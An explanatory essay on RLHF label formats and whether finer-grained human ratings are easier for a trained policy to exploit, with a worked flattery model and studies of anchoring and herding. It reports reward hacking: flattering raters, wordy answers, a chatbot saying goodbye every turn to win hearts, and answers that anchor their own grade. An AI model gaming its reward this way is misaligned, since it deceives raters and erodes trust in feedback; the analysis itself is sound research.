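# Numeric ratings and binary choices: is finer-grained human feedback easier for an optimizer to exploit?

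## Ratings, binary choices and the meaning of attack surface

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as a helpful or tactful answer. People judge samples of the system's output, and training then adjusts the system so that people judge its later output more favorably. Chatbots are the most familiar example today, but much of the early work used simulated robots and video games.

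A user may give feedback by pressing a thumbs-up button, while a paid rater may score an answer 4 out of 5 or pick one of two answers shown side by side. A finer scale can carry more information about how good an answer is, but it may also give the system under training more ways to get a high score it doesn't deserve, for instance by flattering the rater. Whether it does depends on details of the training process that the words "rating" and "choice" usually leave out.

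### From human judgments to a reward

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. It produces answers, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. In the simplest setup, a person would watch everything the policy does and assign the reward directly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues rejected this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) because a policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to review. They instead trained a second model to predict human judgments and used its predictions as the reward. Language-model developers later adopted the same design.

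1. The policy produces answers to a set of prompts, often two or more answers to each prompt.
2. People label the answers.
3. Engineers fit a *reward model* to the labels. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, its prediction of how well people would judge that answer.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

The cycle can then repeat with answers from the improved policy, as in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), which divides the loop into the same four phases. In the 2017 experiments, raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and spent three to five seconds on a typical pair. Their labels covered less than 1% of what the policy did. Almost all of the reward in such a system is therefore predicted by a model trained on a small sample of human judgments.

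Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, write the fourth step as a maximization:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{x} \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \hat{r}(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a possible answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\hat{r}(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. Engineers usually also keep the policy close to the model they started from. The sum has no term for quality itself, so training reinforces a one-point gain in predicted reward equally whether it comes from better content or a more pleasing manner.

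### Four formats for a label

Two properties distinguish the common formats. One is whether the rater judges a single answer or a pair. An *absolute rating* is a judgment of one answer by itself, and a *comparison* is a judgment of two answers against each other. The other property is *resolution*, the number of distinct levels that the label can take, from two upwards. Crossing them gives four cells:

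| | Binary (two levels) | Graded (more than two levels) |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute rating** | Thumbs up or thumbs down | A score from 1 to 5 |
| **Comparison** | "A or B" | "A is much better than B" |

All four exist in practice. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of an online course on RLHF, collects examples of the forms that raters and users see. The research institute Ai2 uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on its demonstration chatbots, and ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side. Graded comparisons include a five-point form with "tie" in the middle and an eight-point form without a tie, which Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. Whether to allow ties is a separate design decision. Adding a tie option to "A or B" raises the resolution from two to three, while leaving it out forces the rater to pick a side even when the answers look equally good.

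People who contrast "numeric ratings" with "binary choices" generally mean a 1–5 score and a choice of "A or B". These formats sit at opposite corners of the table, so switching from one to the other changes both the number of levels and whether the rater judges one answer or two. If a policy trained on 1–5 scores flattered its raters more than a policy trained on "A or B", the cause might be the extra levels or the lack of a second answer, which could have shown the rater what a plain reply looks like. The experiment could not separate the two explanations. A test of resolution alone has to stay within one row, comparing thumbs up/down with 1–5 scores, or "A or B" with a graded comparison. A test of single against paired judgment has to hold the number of levels roughly constant. The word "binary" adds to the confusion because writers use it for both thumbs up/down and "A or B".

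Few datasets include both single and paired judgments of the same material. One that does is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Raters scored each of two answers to a prompt from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and several other attributes, then compared the two, choosing "slightly better", "better" or "much better" in either direction. They could not choose a tie, but they could mark pairs in which neither answer was valid. Three to five people labelled most pairs. The graded preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, but among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one answer 45.5% of the time.

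That figure is weaker support than it seems for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a comparison picks up differences which a 1–5 score loses. Raters had to pick a side, and three raters picking at random would all agree a quarter of the time. Where four or five people labelled a pair, the analysis kept the three labels closest to one another, which raises the rate of chance agreement further. The agreement that chance can't explain has two possible sources, since comparing the answers directly may sharpen raters' judgment, or five levels may be too few to separate the answers. Preferences computed from the scores did comparatively poorly as training data in the team's early experiments, which is stronger evidence that a comparison captures more than the difference between two ratings.

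Training does not always use everything raters record. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer, and stores any ratings separately. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, likewise finds that most large training efforts rely mainly on binary preference labels. So a rater may mark a preference on an eight-point scale, while the reward model learns only from which answer the rater preferred.

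### Turning labels into scores

The standard rule for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

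The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$. The term $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to prefer either answer. If $A$ scores 1 point higher than $B$, the rater has a 73% chance of preferring $A$. The chance rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

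To fit the reward model, engineers adjust its internal parameters so as to make the following loss as small as possible, summed over all the labelled pairs:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

In this formula $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores it 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13, and the parameters move much further. Christiano and colleagues corrected for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however large the gap in scores, which keeps the predicted probability of any choice at or below 95%.

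Two features of the rule matter for any argument about resolution. First, the labels can be purely binary, but the resulting score is continuous, and the policy receives that score as reward. Second, only differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding 100 to every score changes none of them, so the zero point is arbitrary, which is why the 2017 team rescaled its rewards to an average of zero.

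For absolute ratings the usual rule is squared-error regression:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{i} \big(r(x_i, y_i) - s_i\big)^2$$

The index $i$ runs over the labelled answers, and $s_i$ is the rater's rating of answer $y_i$. If three people rate the same answer 3, 4 and 5, the score with the smallest loss is their average, 4. Because the loss depends on the absolute ratings, a lenient rater who adds a point to every answer also adds that point to the reward, whereas it would cancel out if the same rater compared two answers.

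It is tempting to treat Bradley–Terry as the rule for binary labels and regression as the rule for graded ones, but engineers can combine them more freely than that. Wang and colleagues fed the strength of each preference, $m$ = 1, 2 or 3, into the Bradley–Terry loss in two ways. One version subtracts $m$ from the score gap inside $\sigma$, so that a "much better" answer has to win by a wider margin before the loss becomes small. The other multiplies the whole loss by $m$, so that a strong preference counts as much as three slight ones. Whitfill and Slocum went the opposite way and applied squared error to comparisons. They asked raters how much money an improvement from one answer to the other would be worth, and fitted the gap between the two scores to the amount, $w_i$:

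$$L_{\text{money}} = \sum_{i} \big(r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

where $y_i'$ is the improved answer. This is a comparison with very high resolution, and it belongs in the same cell of the table as "A is much better than B".

The choice of rule made little difference to accuracy in the NVIDIA experiments. They used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each require a reward model to score the better of two answers higher. Regression on the helpfulness scores alone reached 93.0%, plain Bradley–Terry 91.5%, and the version that multiplies the loss by $m$ 92.7%. A model trained first with the regression and then with the multiplied loss scored slightly higher, at 93.7%. These percentages measure how well a reward model ranks a fixed set of answers, not how well it performs once a policy starts to search for answers that it overrates.

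### Why early work chose comparisons

Reinforcement learning from numeric human feedback is older than the 2017 work on comparisons. Christiano and colleagues switched to comparing pairs mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. This was especially true for simulated robotics tasks and for behaviours with no ready-made score, such as a backflip.

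They also ran a test without human raters, in which a program that knew the true reward either compared two clips or reported the exact total for each. The team fitted the reward model to the comparisons by Bradley–Terry and to the totals by squared error. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though the numeric labels were free of error. The team attributed this to the wide variation in the size of true rewards, which makes them hard to predict by regression. On Atari video games, where the program in effect reported only whether the reward was positive or negative, neither format was consistently better. Part of the early advantage of comparisons therefore came from curve fitting rather than the psychology of raters.

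Later authors repeated the worry about raters. Whitfill and Slocum, who argue for numeric feedback, say others had avoided it because of noise, calibration and mental effort. The 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, adds that raters use scales inconsistently and drift towards the middle. These objections all concern how accurately labels reflect quality when no model is being optimized against them. Comparisons became standard because they were easier to collect and to fit, so their popularity is not evidence that they are harder to exploit.

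### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. An early example comes from a variant of the same 2017 experiments in which Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. On the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys that repeated the same moves. The reward model had captured only part of what the true reward measured, and the policy maximized that part.

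The labels in this experiment were comparisons generated by the program that knew the true score, so they contained no human error. Reward hacking still occurred, because the policy had reached situations that the early labels did not cover. Gathering labels throughout training reduced the problem. A policy can thus gain undeserved reward in two ways. It can produce answers that people themselves overrate, which makes the labels wrong, or answers that only the reward model overrates, because it predicts badly despite correct labels. The format of the label directly affects the first kind of error. It affects the second only through the fitted model, and switching from scores to comparisons would not have prevented the Pong player's reward hacking.

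### Attack surface

The phrase "attack surface" comes from computer security. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing wanted to know whether a new version of a program was safer than the old one. They proposed counting opportunities for attack instead of known bugs, because a bug count misses undiscovered bugs and treats trivial and disastrous flaws alike. They grouped these opportunities by the things an attacker might want to control or use, the channels through which the attacker could reach them, and the access rights attached to them. For Windows, they listed 20 features, such as open network connections and guest accounts, gave each a weight and added up the weights. Switching on Microsoft's web server sharply raised the total for Windows NT 4.0 but barely changed it for Windows Server 2003.

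Manadhata and Wing (2011) later made the idea more exact in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, which defines the surface as the set of ways in which an adversary can enter a system and potentially cause damage. They point out that a large surface lets an attacker exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and to greater effect, but does not mean that the system has many flaws. In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications*, Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing (2008) give the example of Firefox 1.5 and Firefox 2.0, which contained the same programming error, though the newer version had a smaller attack surface and was immune to attacks that exploited the error. They also warn against simply counting entry points, since each should be weighted by the damage it allows divided by the effort it takes to use.

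*Attack Surface Definitions*, by Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, observes that security professionals do not agree on what "attack surface" means, so anyone who borrows the term has to define it. For human feedback, the attack surface is the set of ways a policy can change the recorded feedback other than by giving better answers. A rater's weakness for flattery corresponds to the programming error in Firefox. The weakness exists whichever feedback format is used, but the format influences how much it affects the reward. The analogy does not extend to the attacker, because a policy needs no hostile intent. Training reinforces whatever scored well, so if compliments scored well, they become more common.

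Put in these terms, a comparison between two feedback formats comes down to three questions:

1. What besides quality can move the label?
2. How strongly can it do so?
3. How far can the reward rise?

The number of levels on a scale does not by itself determine what can move the label. A slider from 1 to 100 has fifty times as many positions as a thumbs up or down, but a compliment can influence the rater in the same way on both. Anyone who argues that finer scales are riskier has to identify something that the extra levels let through. Some biases are also not part of the attack surface. In the data of Wang and colleagues, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Part of the gap may be due to reading order, though the second answers may also have come more often from stronger models. Either way, a policy that does not control the order of presentation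 cannot use the gap to raise its reward, so any order bias only adds error to the labels.

The strength of a trick, such as a confident tone, is hard to compare across formats because the units differ. The tone might add half a point on a 1–5 scale and win an extra 5% of comparisons, but neither figure alone shows which format is more exposed. The useful measure is how much final reward a policy can gain from the trick relative to what it could gain from an honest improvement. That depends on the fitting rule as well as the label. The maximum reward also depends on both, since a rater cannot award more than 5 out of 5, but the Bradley–Terry formula sets no upper limit on the score that a reward model assigns.

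Manadhata and Wing restrict their measure to similar systems, such as two versions of one program. Comparisons of feedback formats need the same restriction. If two training runs also differ in their raters, prompts or fitting rule, a difference in reward hacking cannot be attributed to the label format.

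## Why a finer scale might be easier to exploit

A policy often learns faster from a graded reward than from pass or fail, because a near miss earns partial credit. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends graded rewards for this reason, but warns that a reward with a range has "more ways to be gamed". Verma's rewards come from programs that check answers, though the same worry applies to a person's score out of five. For human feedback, the argument behind the worry has four premises:

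1. A label with more levels records more of the rater's response, including parts that have nothing to do with quality.
2. The answer itself can influence those parts.
3. Training rewards even small movements of the label.
4. A binary choice discards those parts or cancels them out.

If all four premises hold, a policy trained on scores can gain reward from flattery in ways that a policy trained on binary labels can't. Each premise is partly true but also open to a serious objection.

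### What the extra levels record

A thumbs up or down carries at most one bit of information, while a 1–5 rating can carry up to 2.3 bits and a slider from 1 to 100 up to 6.6. The extra information is harmless if it reflects only quality, as in one of Verma's tasks, where the policy draws a box around an object in an image and earns more reward the more its box overlaps the correct one. But a human rating also reflects the rater's mood, temperament and pleasure at a compliment.

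These other influences can be large. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) examined people's ratings of machine translations on a 100-point scale. An individual rater could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation with an average rating of 50.

A policy can exploit only what depends on its answer, so scatter like this is not in itself exploitable. Random differences between raters average out over many labels. On this view, a finer scale measures the same thing more precisely. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turned this idea into a theorem about comparisons. They code a label as 1 if answer A is better, 0 if answer B is better, and a value in between for weaker preferences or ties. They assume only that changing the scale adds no bias, meaning that the average label on every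 scale equals the share of the population that prefers A.

Suppose that share is 80%. A binary label is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. If the scale also has a tie, coded 0.5, the label could be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. Both labels average 0.8, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06. On a five-level scale, the variance can fall to 0.01. Liu and colleagues prove that, for the usual loss functions, the reward model's expected loss is the same at every resolution, and that finer labels limit how much the model can fit noise.

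This result is only partly reassuring, because the 80% who prefer A may include people whom A has flattered. If so, every scale converges on the same inflated figure, and the finer scale gets there with fewer labels. The theorem also doesn't establish that human raters satisfy its assumption. Finer labels did train better reward models in the team's experiments, but those labels came from an existing reward model, using a procedure that automatically satisfied the assumption.

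### What the answer can influence

Much of the difference between one rater's 3 and another's 4 comes from things the policy can't control, such as the rater's generosity or mood. But the policy can add flattery to its answer, or a remark that the answer deserves nine out of ten. Experiments on anchoring suggest that such a remark might raise the rater's own number.

Flattery affects binary labels too, which is a difficulty for the argument. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta's engineers trained a model to predict whether users of the company's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger would press thumbs up. Its scores correlated strongly with those of their main reward model, but the engineers decided that it was too easy to hack to use as a direct reward. Users tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, amid phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night",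 so training on it would encourage flattery. They also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, which led the model to favor wordy answers over clarifying questions.

A policy can produce friendly farewells and wordy answers whenever doing so raises its reward, and a two-level label was enough to reward both. Showing that a 1–5 scale has a larger attack surface would require finding a feature of an answer that raises the rating without making a thumbs up more likely, or that raises the rating by more than its effect on the chance of a thumbs up would predict.

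### How training uses small differences

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy answer each prompt several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. In its standard form, it also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group. If six of eight answers score 4.0 and two flattering ones score 4.1, the flattering answers get +1.7 and the others get −0.6. The result would be the same if the scores were 4 and 5, so a difference of a tenth of a point can affect the policy as much as a difference of a whole point.

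With yes/no rewards, all eight answers might get a "yes". *RLBFF* (2025) points out that GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. A coarse reward can therefore keep a small bias from affecting training. This is the strongest argument for the third premise.

The same coarseness hides small improvements. Verma describes how every answer in a group fails on hard prompts and every answer passes on easy ones, so the policy learns from fewer and fewer prompts as it improves. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) trained a policy to write software applications and reached a 27% pass rate with an all-or-nothing reward and 33% with a graded one.

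More importantly, RLHF usually trains the policy on the reward model's continuous score, not the raw label. *RLBFF*, for example, uses a yes/no reward model but computes the reward from the probability of "yes", so even a small rise in that probability raises the reward. Unanimous groups therefore protect against small biases only when each new answer gets its own two-level reward during training.

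### What a binary choice removes

A thumbs up doesn't show whether the rater was delighted or barely satisfied, while a comparison cancels whatever the two answers have in common, including the rater's leniency.

Neither operation reliably removes flattery. If only one of the two answers flatters the rater, comparing them doesn't cancel the effect. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down may not register a slight increase in a rater's liking for an answer, but some raters are always close to approving, and a compliment will be enough to win approval from some of them. A small model shows how much flattery each format lets through.

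### A worked model

Suppose that a rater's impression of an answer is a sum of four terms:

$$I = q + f + l + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the answer, $f$ is the effect of flattery, $l$ is the rater's leniency and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. For a plain answer of average quality and a rater of average leniency, $q$, $f$ and $l$ are all zero. A flattering version of the same answer has $f = 0.5$.

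Each format turns the impression into a label by a simple rule:

- The rater presses thumbs up if the impression is above 0.5.
- For a 1–5 rating, the rater adds 3 to the impression and rounds to the nearest whole number on the scale. The border between 3 and 4 lies at an impression of 0.5, so a thumbs up corresponds exactly to a 4 or a 5.
- In a choice between two answers, the rater forms an impression of each and picks the higher one.
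- For a graded comparison, the rater reports the difference between the two 1–5 ratings.

Write $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that the noise falls below a given value. The probability of a thumbs up is

$$P(\text{up}) = 1 - \Phi(0.5 - f)$$

which rises from 30.9% to 50% when the answer flatters. The average rating is 1 plus the probabilities of crossing each of the four borders between levels:

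$$E[\text{rating}] = 1 + \sum_{c} \big(1 - \Phi(c - f)\big), \qquad c \in \{-1.5,\ -0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1.5\}$$

Flattery raises the average rating from 3.00 to 3.48. In a binary choice, both impressions contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, so their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The flattering answer beats the plain one with probability $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2})$, or 63.8%, compared with 50% for two plain answers.

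Dividing each change by the standard deviation of its own label makes the formats comparable. The spread in the table is the square root of the average of the variances with and without flattery.

| Format | Without flattery | With flattery | Change | Spread | Change ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 30.9% | 50.0% | 0.191 | 0.481 | 0.40 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 3.00 | 3.48 | 0.477 | 0.998 | 0.48 |
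| Choice between two | 50.0% | 63.8% | 0.138 | 0.490 | 0.28 |
| Graded comparison | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.477 | 1.419 | 0.34 |

Flattery shows up more clearly on the finer scale. Moving from two levels to more raises the ratio by about a fifth, both for single answers and for comparisons. The number of labels needed to detect an effect depends on the square of this ratio, so 100 ratings reveal the flattery about as well as 144 thumbs-up-or-down labels. Adding more levels makes little difference, because even a continuous rating would only raise the ratio to 0.50.

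But $q$ and $f$ enter the formula in the same way. A real improvement of 0.5 in quality would produce exactly the same table, so the finer scale speeds up the learning of flattery and quality by the same factor. In this model, resolution affects how quickly the reward model learns that raters like flattery, but once it has learned this, half a unit of flattery raises the reward as much as half a unit of quality in every format.

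Suppose raters' leniency varies as much as the noise in their impressions, with a standard deviation of 1. A single judgment is then harder to interpret, and the ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.28 for the thumb and from 0.48 to 0.34 for the rating. The ratios for comparisons don't change, because the same $l$ appears in both impressions and drops out of the difference. A plain choice between two answers is now as sensitive to flattery as a thumb, and becomes more sensitive if raters' leniency varies even more. Cancelling leniency therefore makes both quality and flattery easier to learn.

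Flattery stops affecting a comparison only if both answers contain the same amount of it. The choice then returns to 50–50, so new labels don't reward flattery any further, but they don't push the policy back toward plain answers either.

### Binary votes add up to a score

Averaged binary votes approximate a continuous score. A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down has two levels, but the average of 100 such votes has 101. In the model, flattery raises that average from 31% to 50%, while chance typically moves it by about 5 percentage points. A much weaker compliment, with $f = 0.05$, raises approval from 30.9% to 32.6%, which is too small a change to notice in 100 votes but clear in 100,000. Anyone who knows the threshold can also calculate the average impression from the approval rate. An approval rate of 30.9% corresponds to an average impression of 0, and 50% corresponds to 0.5.

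Small differences between answers show up in the average of many thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings because raters are noisy. If every rater had the same impression and the same threshold, a compliment that raised the impression from 0 to 0.4 would not change any rating. A reward model learns from many similar answers, so it can average across them even when each has only one label.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on one of the coarsest labels in use, the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a message. Users add one to about 0.1% of messages. The model learned to predict the probability of a heart from a million examples, with the share of hearted messages raised to 10%. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts.

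In the worked model, a 0.1% approval rate corresponds to a threshold about 3.1 standard deviations above the average impression. The ratio for flattery drops to about 0.07, so detecting the same effect would take roughly 30 times as many heart-or-no-heart labels as ordinary thumbs ratings, which is little protection when there are a million examples. When Han and colleagues gave the predicted probability of a heart the largest weight they tested, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, users gave 28% more hearts, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye on every turn. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to earn a heart.

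Judge models can produce a fine scale from a single judgment. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a judge model rates answers from 1 to 5, but the training reward is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5, the reward is 4.4. Widening the scale to seven levels brought no improvement. The number of levels a rater sees can therefore be a poor guide to how fine the reward is.

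### Assumptions that could change the result

The size of the noise matters a good deal. Suppose it has a standard deviation of only 0.1, as it might for a judge model that gives nearly the same verdict each time, and flattery adds 0.2. An answer in the middle of level 3 stays a 3 about 99.9% of the time with or without the flattery, so rounding hides it. But in a direct choice between two otherwise equal answers, the flattering one wins 92% of the time. With noise this small, the binary choice is by far the most exposed format, even though it has the fewest levels.

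Judge models that assess recorded speech show a similar pattern. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), one judge gave a recording the same whole-number score with and without added silence in 84–86% of cases. When it compared the two versions directly, it preferred the one with added silence only about 7% of the time, counting ties as half. A policy could exploit this bias against an irrelevant feature just as well as a bias toward one, by leaving out pauses.

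The model also assumes that the policy can't affect leniency, but *CharacterFlywheel* gives a reason to doubt this. It reports that the ratio of positive to negative feedback varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, and that reward models could score well by recognizing the kind of conversation instead of judging the answer. A policy could therefore raise its absolute ratings without improving, by steering users towards the kinds of conversation they rate leniently. Comparing two replies at the same point in a conversation would cancel the leniency that applies to both, however many levels the comparison used.

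Engineers may also do more with labels than average them. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) found that more elaborate methods gain a larger advantage over plain averaging as feedback becomes finer. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) combines comparisons with graded scores by treating both as imperfect measurements of the same underlying ability, and corrects the graded scores for each judge's severity. Such methods can remove much of the difference between strict and lenient raters, but they don't remove the effect of flattery that impresses both, because it looks the same as ability in comparisons and in scores.

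The most important assumption is that flattery and quality affect the judgment in the same way under every format. It fails if asking for a number changes what raters focus on. A rater giving a score might go by how much they like the answer overall, while a rater comparing two answers might check which one is correct. Suppose flattery added 0.5 to the impression behind a rating but only 0.2 to the impression behind a choice, while each unit of quality added 1 to both. The same compliment would then have the effect of 0.5 units of quality under ratings and 0.2 under comparisons. That would make ratings easier to exploit, but the cause would be the switch from judging one answer to judging two. Resolution itself would be the cause only if flattery counted for more, relative to quality, when a rater scores an answer from 1 to 5 than when the same rater gives it a thumbs up or down.

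## Anchoring and differences in how raters use a scale

The same number can stand for different levels of quality depending on who gives it and when, which researchers call *miscalibration*. One rater's 3 may be another's 4, and the same rater may be stricter in the evening than in the morning. This is a common complaint about numeric feedback, but an optimizer can exploit it only where an answer can change how the rater uses the scale.

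### Four distortions

Suppose an average rater would give a weak answer 2, a fair answer 3 and a good answer 4 on a 1–5 scale. *Leniency* adds the same amount to every rating, so a rater who is lenient by one point gives 3, 4 and 5. *Preference for extremes* moves ratings away from the midpoint, and might produce 1, 3 and 5. *Drift* is a change in one rater's standard over a session. If a rater becomes one point stricter every hour and reads the answers an hour apart, weakest first, all three get a 2. *Anchoring* is a shift towards a number or claim the rater has already seen. If a 5 appears next to the weak answer and the rater moves 40% of the way towards it, the weak answer gets 3.2, more than the fair answer's 3.

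The table also includes two binary labels. For the first, the rater gives a thumbs up to any answer they would rate 3.5 or higher. For the second, the rater reads the weak answer and the fair answer together and picks one.

| Distortion | Ratings (weak, fair, good) | Answers that get a thumbs up | Choice between weak and fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, 4 | Good | Fair |
| Leniency | 3, 4, 5 | Fair and good | Fair |
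| Preference for extremes | 1, 3, 5 | Good | Fair |
| Drift | 2, 2, 2 | None | Fair |
| Anchoring | 3.2, 3, 4 | Good | Weak |

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating is as susceptible to leniency and drift as a five-point rating, because both effects change how good an answer must be for the rater to approve it. Only asking the rater to choose between two answers cancels these effects.

The policy normally can't control a rater's leniency, preference for extreme ratings or drift, but its answer might contain an anchor. Anchoring is also the only distortion in the example that changes which of two answers the rater chooses. If the pull were 50% instead of 40%, the weak answer would get a thumbs up as well.

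Averaging ratings gives more influence to raters who use the ends of the scale. Suppose one such rater gives a flattering answer 5 and a plain one 1, while two moderate raters give the flattering answer 2 and the plain one 3. The flattering answer has the higher average, 3.0 against 2.3, although two of the three raters prefer the plain one. Graded comparisons have the same problem, since preferences of +4, −1 and −1 for the flattering answer average +0.67. A binary comparison counts each rater equally, so the plain answer wins. The extra levels therefore change which answer wins, but the policy gains undeserved reward only if the raters who favor extremes also tend to like flattery, and only if their 5s reflect habit instead of unusually strong preferences.

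### Ratings next to a displayed number

Much of the evidence on anchored ratings comes from recommender systems, which often show people a prediction of how they would rate a film or product. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) describes three experiments with users of MovieLens, a film site created for research. According to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*, users in the first experiment rated films a second time while the site displayed predictions, some of which differed from their earlier ratings. Their ratings were generally consistent but tended to shift towards the false predictions, and some users changed a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse. In the second experiment, users rated films for the first time. The site showed some of them predictions that were too high or too low and showed a control group its accurate predictions. Ratings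 leaned towards the inflated or lowered number.

A shift from negative to positive would have changed a thumbs up or down as well as a star rating. In the third experiment, users rated films again on three different scales, and Cosley and colleagues found their ratings fairly consistent across the scales. Users preferred the finer scales to a simple thumbs up or down. To learn whether finer scales are also easier to anchor, researchers would have to show the same false prediction to people using different scales, then compare how much it shifted ratings on each scale relative to how much real differences between films shifted them.

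In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested this question in three laboratory experiments. In two of them, people watched a television program and rated it immediately afterwards, so they could not have been using the predicted rating they were shown to make up for a faded memory. The prediction still influenced their ratings. In the third experiment, which varied the size of the distortion for each participant, the effect was continuous and linear. Even small exaggerations would therefore raise ratings in proportion to their size. For example, if a prediction one star too high added 0.3 stars to a person's rating, a prediction half a star too high would add about 0.15.

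The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded from this that the effect was not purely numerical, since a number alone would have shifted ratings equally whatever its source. People seem to treat the prediction partly as information about the program they are rating. This matters for a policy that grades its own answers, because raters have good reason to distrust those grades.

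Recommender systems also resemble RLHF in that the ratings people submit become data for later predictions. Operators often judge a recommender by how close its predictions come to those ratings, so a false prediction that pulls ratings towards itself will look more accurate than it was. An engineer can break this loop by hiding the prediction until the user has rated the item. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) investigated whether displaying ratings differently could reduce the bias. Neither remedy helps if the anchor is a sentence in the answer, because the rater has to read it.

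### One early vote

Other people's judgments also influence binary votes. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor demonstrated this in a five-month randomized trial on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that, out of 101,281 new comments, the researchers immediately gave 4,049 an up-vote and 1,942 a down-vote, and left the other 95,290 alone. Because they assigned the votes at random, the quality of the comments could not explain later differences between the groups.

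The single up-vote made the next vote 32% more likely to be positive and raised comments' final scores by 25% on average. MIT News reports that it also made a comment 30% more likely to end up with a very high score. After the false down-vote, some later users also voted down, while others voted up to correct it, and in the long run the two effects roughly canceled out. The researchers detected herding on the false up-vote in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or the "fun" category.

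Users could vote up, vote down or not vote, so the extra up-votes might have come from people who would otherwise not have voted. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team observed the same users repeatedly to separate a change in who voted from a change in what they thought. The false votes drew attention to comments and led to more voting, but the team found little evidence that they attracted a particular type of voter. The share of up-votes changed within groups of similar users, and Taylor concludes that changed opinions account for a significant part of the effect.

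A 32% increase in up-voting can come from a small change in people's impressions. In the worked model from the previous section, if 5% of viewers would normally up-vote a comment, a 32% increase brings the figure to 6.6%. For that to happen, the average impression would have to rise by only 0.14 standard deviations of the noise. If 31% would normally up-vote it, the average impression would have to rise by 0.27 standard deviations.

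Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar trials on Reddit, with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. A random up-vote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average but did not clearly raise the average for comments. A random down-vote lowered the scores of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%, with no sign of the correction that Muchnik's team saw. Reddit shows high-scoring items first and initially displays only the top 200 comments in a thread, so an early vote also changes how many people see an item. Some of the difference in final scores may therefore reflect visibility instead of opinion. The earlier trial was a cleaner test of influence because its site did not order comments by score.

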